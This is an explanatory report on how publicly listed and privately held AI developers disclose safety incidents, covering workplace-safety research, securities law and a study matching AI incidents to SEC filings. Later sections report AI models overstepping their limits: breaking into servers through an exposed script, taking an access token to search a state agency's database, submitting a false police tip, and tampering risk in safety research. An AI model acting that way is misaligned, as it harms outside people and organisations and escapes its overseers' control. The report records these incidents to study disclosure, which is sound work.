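Pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts may make listed companies less safe for their workers. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared listed companies that met or just beat these forecasts with others that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that barely reached the target are the most likely to have strained their operations to do so. About one in 24 workers at these companies suffered an injury or illness, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication. The data covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces. Caskey and Ozel put the increase at between 5% and 15%, depending on the method, in an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers as *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

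The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending. The effect was weaker where workers had strong unions, where the company sold more to the government, and where injuries did more to raise its insurance premiums. In each case, a union, customer or insurer could make injuries expensive for the company. The study includes no private companies, though, and a private company trying to satisfy a lender or attract its next investor may put workers at risk in the same ways.

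Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies covered by more analysts. These companies also invested more in safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. Analysts therefore do not seem to be uniformly bad for safety, and may monitor how managers pursue profit as well as press them for it.

Private equity buyouts show what can happen when a listed company leaves the stock exchange. An investment firm buys all the shares, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell the company later at a profit. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, traced 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed American companies that were bought out between 1997 and 2007. Annual injuries per 100 workers fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11% to 15%, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere.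 The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted until at least the fourth.

Government safety officials also found violations less often in surprise inspections after buyouts, which could not easily have happened if the new owners had only stopped recording injuries. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners gathered more information throughout the business, sometimes about safety. A company could therefore know more about its own accidents after leaving the public market, while publishing less about itself.

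The same researchers found some evidence that short-term market pressure had been part of the problem. The improvement was larger at companies that had been followed by many analysts or whose institutional shareholders had traded frequently. An earlier version of their paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), reported no such improvement after buyouts of companies that were already private, which suggests that private equity ownership alone was not responsible. But private equity firms choose which companies they buy, and buyouts change managers, debts and strategy as well as whether a company is listed.

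Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 American coal mines with 1,411 ultimate owners, 68 of which were listed at some point. When a mine passed from a private owner to a listed one, or its existing parent company went public, output per hour of work rose by 13.2%. Inspectors' citations for hazards with a low probability of causing an accident rose by nearly 57%. Deaths also increased roughly fourfold relative to the sample average, although that figure is less certain than the others because fatal accidents are rare.

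Listed owners tolerated more of the hazards that were unlikely to hurt anyone, which save money in most years but occasionally kill. They did not appear to tolerate the hazards most likely to cause injury. The change was concentrated in mines with the largest productivity gains, and all of it occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders in a listed company cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers under pressure in a poor year raise output by taking risks that will probably never become known.

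They also found the difference only at mines near the company's headquarters. Private owners seem to have taken more care where they lived among the miners, and a change to scattered shareholders removed that restraint. When the safety agency closed or moved a few of its inspection offices, listed companies' mines that ended up much further from an inspector had more violations and produced more coal. Private companies' mines showed no such change. The agency made these changes, not the companies, so this is some of the best evidence that outside checks matter most for owners without close ties to the people at risk.

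In a 2020 study of American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur environmental penalties. Companies backed by private equity did no better than listed ones. This differs from the injury results, perhaps because an injured worker costs the employer money while emissions mostly harm other people. A private equity firm preparing a company for sale therefore has a financial reason to reduce injuries but not emissions.

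Catherine Hausman studied American nuclear reactors after regulated utilities sold about half of them to independent power companies. She reported in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate and on some measures improved. The sales did more to replace regulated prices with market prices than to change who could buy shares in the owners, because large listed companies were among both the buyers and the sellers. Her findings still show that a stronger profit motive need not make a plant more dangerous. An unsafe reactor may have to shut down and earn nothing, whereas a coal mine with an unlikely hazard can usually keep producing. Every American reactor also has government inspectors on site.

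### What each research method can prove

| Method | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing listed and private companies under one reporting rule | Differences in what the law demands | Hidden differences between companies that list and those that do not |
| Following factories through a buyout | Permanent features of each factory | Buyers pick their targets and change much besides listing |
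| Following mines as they gain or lose a listed owner | Geology, location and mining method | A new owner may bring new managers and plans |
| Opening the books of companies that used to hide them | Guesswork about what silent companies had to hide | The new law may have changed their behaviour before researchers could look |
| Studying secrets that outsiders exposed | Doubt about whether the company knew | Secrets that stayed hidden may be different |

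None of these methods assigns ownership at random. Following one mine or factory over time is much better than comparing different companies, and Gilje and Wittry found no sign that safety at the mines was already changing before the sale. Shai Bernstein came closer to a random test in a 2015 study of innovation. He compared companies that completed a stock exchange listing with others that had applied but were more likely to withdraw because the market fell after they applied. Using his approach to study accident reporting would give more convincing evidence than the studies above, provided that the companies that withdrew still had to report their accidents.

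### Which predictions survive

The cyberattack study supports the prediction that companies disclose mild incidents more readily than serious ones. It also suggests that large companies leave more out of their reports to investors, since most of the attacks that companies dismissed as immaterial were on companies followed by many analysts. However, some of those attacks really were minor.

Germany fits the prediction that private companies tell their investors more than they tell the public. German courts enforced shareholders' right to see the accounts throughout the years when the public's right went largely unenforced, so companies did not always share this information with shareholders voluntarily. The record also contradicts the idea that companies will end up disclosing information whenever outsiders know they have it. Everyone knew these companies had accounts, but most did not publish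 them, so outsiders could infer little from any one company's refusal.

The fines worked in Germany because the authorities knew exactly which documents were missing. Regulators have no such list of AI incidents. The German experience shows that penalties can force companies to hand over information they are known to have, but it does not show what happens when companies can avoid collecting it.

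Research only indirectly supports the prediction that private developers will take longer than listed ones to disclose similar incidents. British private companies were slower than listed ones to show losses in their accounts, but listed American companies also delayed bad news. None of these studies compared how quickly the two kinds of company disclosed the same sort of accident. The European results on business groups are evidence against the claim that listed companies are always more candid.

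### How far the findings apply to AI developers

AI development lacks coal mining's decades of standard records from every company, backed by inspectors. The safety findings are therefore better evidence about how owners treat risk than about how many AI incidents to expect.

The finding that applies most readily to AI developers is that listed mine owners allowed more low-probability hazards when profits were under pressure. Much AI safety work guards against events that will probably not happen in any given quarter, so it is an easy cost to cut. The difference between listed and private companies may be smaller among AI developers, because the founders who control Meta and SpaceX can ignore a disappointing quarter, and privately held developers that need billions from investors may feel as much pressure as listed ones.

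Private mine owners' main advantage may not apply to AI developers at all. Those owners were more careful near their own headquarters, among people they might meet. An AI model could damage the systems of a clinic or company on another continent, whose staff would be strangers to the developer's owners, however few owners there were. The pollution results, in which only independent private companies did better, are a closer guide to this kind of harm than the injury figures.

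The cyberattack study is the closest match on disclosure, but the companies in it were the victims. A developer whose model broke into someone else's system would be responsible for the intrusion, so it would have more to fear from lawsuits and more reason to stay quiet. It would also be less able to keep the incident secret, because the victim might find the intruder first.

The small number of AI developers is also a limit. Researchers needed data from thousands of workplaces to detect an 11% to 15% fall in injuries after buyouts. Among a dozen AI developers, one unusually open or secretive chief executive could easily outweigh an effect of that size.

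## Listed developers: what reaches their securities filings

SEC filings are one kind of disclosure that researchers have been able to compare with a large sample of AI incidents. A company listed in the United States files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and current reports (Form 8-K) on important events in between. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with these filings. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had mentioned neither beforehand nor in its next filing. How alarming this is depends on what US law requires companies to tell investors, which is less than many people assume.

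### When an incident is material

A company generally has to tell investors only what is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The court was concerned that if the standard were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information".

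In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks while holding them. The court ruled that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large it would be "in light of the totality of the company activity". On this approach, a 10% chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit matters about as much as a certain loss of $200 million. This arithmetic is only a guide, since the court refused to reduce materiality to a formula.

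A near miss can be material even if it cost nothing. Suppose a model breaks into an outside system during a test, as models from Meta and Google did in 2026, and the news raises investors' estimate of the chance of a future $10 billion loss from 1% to 5%. Their expected loss has risen by $400 million. Keeping the incident secret doesn't make it immaterial, because materiality depends on how investors would react if they knew.

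But the court held that a false statement breaks the main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, only if it concerns a material fact. So a large company could falsely deny a minor AI incident without breaking that rule.

### Why size matters

If an AI accident costs its developer $200 million, the loss is 2% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 0.05% at one with revenue of $400 billion. The smaller company would find it hard to argue that investors don't need to know about the accident. The larger one could reasonably leave it out of its filings, even though the people harmed would be no better off. Its loss would have to reach $8 billion to take the same share of revenue.

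A loss that is small relative to revenue might still matter to investors if it threatened a product they were counting on for growth, or if it suggested that managers had lied. An incident at Google DeepMind could matter to Alphabet's shareholders for either reason. But outsiders rarely see the incidents that managers decided were immaterial.

An AI laboratory may have to report more as an independent listed company than as a division of a much larger one, even if its models are equally dangerous in both cases.

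### When a warning becomes misleading

Listed companies put most of what they tell investors about AI risk under the heading "Risk Factors". Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, according to the National Law Review, but it does not require them to list accidents.

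*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) found that the share of companies that mentioned AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these mentions were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

A warning can mislead investors if the event it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google's investigators found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the profile data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers since 2015, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit revives Alphabet securities fraud lawsuit*. Alphabet's annual report in February 2018 had described a breach as something that might happen. Shareholders alleged that Alphabet failed to update the warning in later quarterly reports, even though the danger was real by then, according to *Hypothetical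 Risk Factors* (2021), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed. According to Jim Hamilton's securities law blog (2022), the judges reasoned that a warning about purely future risks can mislead investors when some of those risks "may already have come to fruition". Alphabet argued that a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. The Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

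In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had sold Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook privately asked for the data to be deleted, but its annual report for 2016 still warned only that outsiders might misuse such data. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, and Facebook's shares fell nearly 7% on the next trading day.

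The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook's risk warnings were false. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a decision. In *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then allowed the part of the claim about the original sale of the data to continue. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge replied that such filings exist to inform the market. The ruling does not establish that Facebook meant to deceive anyone.

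The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which backed Facebook in the case, disputes this reading of the law. It argues that reasonable investors know risk factors are about the future and do not read them as a history of the company. In its appeal, Alphabet listed two federal appeals courts that take a similar view and four, including the Ninth Circuit, that do not. The Ninth Circuit's view matters most for AI because so many American developers are based in California.

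Companies can often reduce this legal risk without telling investors about any particular incident. Soon after the Alphabet ruling, lawyers writing on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal articles, advised companies to add a disclaimer that the risks they list may already have happened. Saying nothing can be safer still. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that private investors can sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over half-truths but not over pure omissions, even when SEC rules require the information. The SEC can still act on such omissions.

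A small edit in Meta's securities filings shows how little a careful company needs to reveal. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta warned that new AI products "may introduce" vulnerabilities. On 17 April, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords on other people's Instagram accounts. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta stated that new products "have introduced" vulnerabilities. The passages that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce from that report do not mention the Instagram attack, and Meta may have changed the words for another reason. Either way, an investor reading the new version would learn that something had gone wrong, but not what or when.

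The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants shorter risk sections. He suggested in February 2026 that companies now list nearly every conceivable problem to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). In May the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to the CHRO Association (2026), a group for personnel executives. The Alphabet lawsuit centered on quarterly reports, so under the proposal companies would have fewer reports in which an outdated warning could expose them to a lawsuit.

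### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these warnings anticipate real harm. Their method had four steps.

1. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026.
2. They identified the organisation that had provided or deployed each AI system. For 328 of these organisations that were registered with the SEC, they gathered 18,229 filings.
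3. They sorted the incidents, and the risk-factor passages that mentioned AI, into the same 24 types of risk. Examples are privacy violations, security vulnerabilities and disinformation.
4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already warned of that type of risk, and whether its next filing did so or reported the incident itself.

Only 1,901 incidents had suitable filings both before and after them.

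| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of this type of risk beforehand | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| No such warning beforehand | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how incidents were matched to the company's risk warnings. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the incident counted as disclosed because Alphabet's latest annual report had mentioned AI risks "related to harmful content". Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. That incident counted as missed because none of Alphabet's warnings covered that type of harm.

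The standard is very generous, because Alphabet could have written its sentence about harmful content without knowing of any incident, and readers of the filing would not have learned about the student. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings, or 1.7%. Another 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 of the incidents that companies had supposedly covered and found that almost half of the matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI.

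These figures fit the prediction that stock market listing leads to longer general warnings. They do not show whether listed companies volunteer fewer details than private ones, because the study includes no filings by private companies.

### Which harms companies mention

Companies disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or was vulnerable to attack. They disclosed the risk behind only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, meaning damage to the information available to the public, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Disclosure rates for discrimination, privacy violations and several other harms to users or workers fell in between.

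| Kind of harm | Incidents | Never disclosed, earlier years | Never disclosed, recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use, employment | 688 | 76% (before 2024) | 30% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 169 | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Across all kinds of incident, the share that matched no warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because the number of incidents matching a warning rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. The number matching no warning hardly changed, staying between about 25 and 35 a quarter, so the drop in the share overstates any improvement in candour.

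Most companies added their warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rarely in response to an accident of their own. The researchers counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk. More than a quarter were in the first three months of 2024, when companies filed their first annual reports covering a full year of ChatGPT's availability. Only 6% came within 12 months after an incident of the same type at that company. A company can copy a broad list of AI risks into its annual report without having learned anything about its own products, and the list will still cover many future accidents.

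One of the study's own checks is consistent with this. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to see how many would match an earlier warning by chance. For system failures, 54% matched by chance, compared with 62% in the real data, so companies' warnings anticipated this kind of accident only slightly better than chance. For social system harms, 29% would have matched by chance but only 1% did, so the study is most convincing about what companies leave out.

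Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet and 41% at Meta. Most of Tesla's incidents involve driver-assistance features, whose dangers it has discussed in its filings since 2016. Tesla also acknowledged in its annual report filed in February 2021 that its vehicles had been involved in accidents. Crashes bring lawsuits and recalls, and they threaten a feature that helps sell Tesla's cars. Meta's incidents are much more varied and include scams and discrimination. Meta had warned of the relevant risk before 61% of its system failures, so the two companies differ less when their incidents are similar.

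Both companies are listed, as are Amazon and Apple. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. In one of Amazon's cases, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be immaterial to a company of this size, especially if AI is not its main business. This supports the prediction that larger parent companies leave more out, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Alphabet is also very large and a few broad sentences about AI covered many of its incidents.

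### How far to trust the figures

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every incident and filing passage, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked samples. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Opus agreed very closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages. The two models agreed less well on who had deployed a system, with scores between 0.66 and 0.84. Both models come from Anthropic and could share blind spots, so Opus's agreement with the human is better evidence that the labels are accurate than the models' agreement with each other.

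The choice of categories affects the results more. If a warning about any risk in the same broad area counts as a match, the share of incidents missed falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%. For social system harms, the share missed falls from 98% to 58% and then to 33%. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably object that the broader categories group unlike risks together, so that a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as a warning about damage to the news media. Social system harms are the most often missed at every level of detail, but the 98% figure depends on using the narrowest categories.

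The incidents were also hard to date. The researchers knew when the harm began for 1,036 of the matched incidents and used the date a database listed for the rest. Using the database date for every incident would have lowered the share missed only to 47%.

A more serious limit is that the databases depend heavily on news coverage. An incident a developer kept secret would not appear in them, so the study cannot measure how much companies conceal. It compares their filings with what journalists and others already knew.

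### The case for the companies

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that a company can leave an AI harm out of its filings without breaking the law. The SEC's job is to protect investors, and Item 105 covers what is material to an investment in the whole company. If Alphabet reported every misleading AI-generated image in Google Search, shareholders would get the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid.

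That is a good reason not to treat the 950 missed incidents as 950 cover-ups. It also means that people who are not investors cannot rely on securities filings to learn how AI might harm them. In 245 of the 383 cases where companies did disclose a failure of an AI system, they named only themselves as possible victims in the relevant passages, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

Supporters of financial materiality argue that harm to other people eventually costs a company money, and that investors will then hear about it. The alternative is impact materiality, the test of whether a company's activity matters to the people it affects, even if it costs the company nothing. Requiring companies to apply both tests is called double materiality. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards do this for ten topics, such as climate change and the treatment of workers, but none is specifically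 about AI.

The record partly supports the proponents of financial materiality. Companies now disclose privacy risks much more often than they did, and people whose privacy a company violates can often complain to a regulator or seek compensation. Companies almost never mention the risk of a decline in the quality of public debate, which rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Fraud is harder to classify because deepfake advertisements on Facebook harm the specific people they deceive, but American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Companies failed to disclose the risk behind 42% of fraud incidents.

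This pattern suggests that companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for. But Allmendinger and colleagues saw only the companies' filings, not their costs, so they cannot tell whether an incident missing from the filings cost the company nothing or whether investors should have heard about it.

If harms reach the filings because of what they cost the company, governments could raise that cost. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would also grow with the company, so the company's size would not make it immaterial. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the European Commission, which can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of annual global revenue, or up to $24 billion for a company with $400 billion in revenue. Such a company could not call a serious prospect of that fine immaterial, but it could leave out a fixed fine of $200 million as easily as the accident described earlier.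 Some researchers would rather require companies to report AI incidents directly on Form 8-K.

### What the study reveals about ownership

Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 (about three quarters) involved no organisation registered with the SEC. These cannot all be attributed to private developers. In at least 1,706 cases, all involving misuse or malicious actors, the records did not name a provider or deployer of the system. Some of the organisations named in the records used AI without developing it.

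Even so, disclosure rules for listed companies did not cover several of the developers linked to the most incidents. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next among the organisations the study left out. The ranking is a raw count and does not measure safety, but it shows that these rules missed some of the developers the public had most reason to ask about.

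The study cannot show whether listed developers are more open than private ones, because it has no comparison group of private developers. OpenAI was not in the matched sample because it had no annual reports to examine, and disclosures on its website did not count. A fair comparison would classify everything OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish, wherever it appears, by the same 24 types of risk and check it against similar incidents.

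Five listed companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results largely describe how their legal departments handle disclosure. Stock market listings in 2026 have also brought X and Anthropic, which the study left out, under the SEC's disclosure rules.

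## Privately held developers, and what changes when they list their shares

Privately held companies rarely have to file annual reports. A private developer still has to give information to some people, but nearly all of them have promised to keep it confidential. The public learns about its safety incidents mainly from what the developer volunteers and what other people find out. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a rare chance to see what changes when a developer sells shares to the public, but very little time has passed since then.

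### What a private developer has to tell, and to whom

Large investors usually get information under a contract that entitles them to regular accounts, a budget and sometimes a board seat, provided they keep what they learn confidential. These contracts cover finances rather than safety incidents, so an investor who wants to know about incidents has to ask or learn about them at board meetings. The ban on securities fraud also applies to private companies. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had misled investors about what its machines could do. A private developer therefore can't legally lie to its investors about a serious incident, but it can tell them about it without telling the public.

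Employees often own shares too. If an American private company sells its staff more than $10 million of shares in a year, it must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Staff normally have to keep these confidential as well.

Business customers can insist on a contract that requires the developer to tell them about security breaches affecting their data. Such a clause wouldn't cover a model breaking into someone else's system, since the customers' own data would be untouched.

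The public has almost no legal right to information from a privately held AI developer. A company that raises money privately in the United States files a short notice with the SEC that gives the size of the offering and names its directors, but does not describe how its products behave. Some laws on data breaches and AI safety still apply to private companies, because they depend on what a company does, not on who owns it.

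### How a very large company can stay private

American law can require a company to report publicly even if it never lists its shares, once it has more than $10 million in assets and too many shareholders. In 2012, the JOBS Act raised the shareholder limit from 500 to either 2,000 in total or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, a category made up mostly of institutions and wealthy people. The Act also excluded employees who received their shares as pay from the count.

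Suppose a developer has 1,500 outside shareholders, all accredited, and 5,000 employees who received shares as pay. Under the old rule, all 6,500 counted as shareholders, which was 13 times the limit. The new rule excludes the employees, leaving 1,500, so the developer can stay private. The real number of owners may be far higher, because a fund that pools money from a thousand people normally counts as one shareholder.

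The old limit did push companies towards the stock market. Facebook told prospective investors in January 2011 that it expected to pass 500 shareholders that year, and it listed in May 2012. But the JOBS Act probably explains less of the size of today's private companies than people assume. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa argued in 2020 that a 1996 law had already made it much easier to raise large sums privately, which let founders put off listing. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows AI. A company that can raise that much privately doesn't need to list to raise money until very late.

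### What developers volunteer, and why

Developers began publishing safety documents before any law required them to. These include system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests, and threat reports, which cover misuse by criminals and spies. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a broader risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but showed the full text to technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This kind of review is a useful check on a company's claim that it has to keep something secret, although the company picks the reviewers.

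Openness can help a developer attract customers and staff. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, who have more reason than most to care how a supplier handles failures. The State of AI, a news site, describes a researcher who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later quit. The site argues that warning about AI while building it has been good, cheap marketing for the company.

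But the commercial reward is for looking trustworthy, which isn't quite the same as reporting everything. A report that a model broke into a real network may frighten some customers and impress others with what the model can do, while a report of a record-keeping failure won't impress any of them.

### An incident that nobody else had noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is the best evidence that a private developer will publish embarrassing near misses. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used the script to read its own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched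 the agency's database "without paying the fee".

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. One page had a police tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form. Its instructions had ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms.

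Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on TechCrunch and the BBC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 or 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic tells the public | 83 |

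The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay was in detection. The disclosure lag was 11 days, so a law requiring instant publication would have shortened the delay by only that much.

The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on, so they would probably not have traced it to Anthropic, which makes the company's decision to come forward more impressive. By 9 October, however, Anthropic had told the police, the other agencies involved and the White House, and the police put out their own press release, so the news was likely to come out anyway. Anthropic's real choice was its earlier decision to look for such cases and tell the organisations affected.

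Readers still have to take much of the disclosure on trust. Anthropic left out most of the organisations' names and some technical detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also judged for itself that these cases were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

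### Incidents that outsiders revealed

In April 2026, news of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview reached the public from outside Anthropic. The company had announced the model on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. A small group in a private Discord chat got in the same day, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, The Next Web reports. One member's job with an outside contractor also helped, according to Fortune (2026).

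Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic then confirmed that it was "investigating a report" of access through a supplier's systems (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The members had been using Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

The disclosure lag could be anywhere from zero to 14 days, depending on when Anthropic found out. If it knew before Bloomberg told it, it withheld the information. Its statement fits better with having learned from Bloomberg, in which case it hid nothing but failed for two weeks to notice strangers using its most closely guarded model. A stricter duty to disclose would have made no difference in that case. Strictly, this was a security breach rather than a safety incident, because people, rather than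 the model, broke the rules.

DeepSeek has a thinner record of disclosing incidents. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, and the public learned of the exposure from Wiz. DeepSeek faces less pressure than Anthropic to explain itself because it depends less on foreign business customers and gives away its main models for others to run.

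Before SpaceX bought it, xAI mostly explained failures that people had already seen. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, and in July it praised Hitler. Within days of each incident, xAI blamed the first on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and the second on a faulty software update. Both had happened in public, so the company could hardly have denied them. It was less open about its tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published a short one some weeks later.

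The three companies handled disclosure very differently while they were all private. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, xAI explained what its users had seen, and DeepSeek left the announcement to Wiz. Three companies are too few to show how private developers behave in general. Anthropic's 11-day lag was short for a company with no public shareholders to inform, which doesn't fit the prediction that private developers take longer, though a single case can't refute it.

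### What a prospectus demands

When a developer sells shares to the public, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Omissions are therefore riskier in the registration statement than in later annual reports, where private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for silence alone. If listing forces developers to disclose unpublished incidents, it is most likely to do so in the registration statement.

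Anthropic's behaviour may have started to change well before its shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement, and it published all the year's main incident reports after that date, including the July report on Claude's break-ins during security tests. A company preparing to list has reasons to disclose bad news before anyone buys the shares, and other reasons to avoid creating more of it. The months between the announcement and the start of trading are therefore not a clean baseline for how Anthropic reported incidents before listing.

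AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publicly file every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic sent its first draft before it had announced any of the break-ins. Comparing that draft with the final version may help researchers see what the company thought investors needed to know once the incidents were public, though some differences would have other causes, such as the SEC's comments.

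### Anthropic's warnings before and after

Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, 17 days after the post about the police tip. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) had examined how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The table sets some of the company's earlier publications beside sentences from the prospectus quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and ABC News's *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

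| Subject | What Anthropic had already published | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting on their own | Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Use inside the company | A model could tamper with Anthropic's systems or alter the results of safety research | Misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" and introduce vulnerabilities |
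| Hackers' misuse | Hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 | "Bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities" |
| Safeguards | Training alone is not yet enough, at least in the short term | Safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" |

The general risks are much the same in both columns, but the prospectus sentences are far less detailed. The first presents as a possibility something close to what the company had reported as fact three days earlier. That isn't necessarily misleading, because nine test runs are not harm "at scale" and a court would read the sentence alongside the rest of the filing. The sentence about hackers acknowledges past attacks but doesn't mention that Claude was the AI in one of them.

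The wording on safeguards is more careful. Alphabet and Facebook got into legal trouble for warning that something might happen when it already had. The phrase "have been and may in the future again be" avoids this problem by acknowledging past events. Anthropic used the same construction for weapons, telling investors that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone trying to build them. Investors learn that the danger is real, but not when a safeguard failed or who was harmed.

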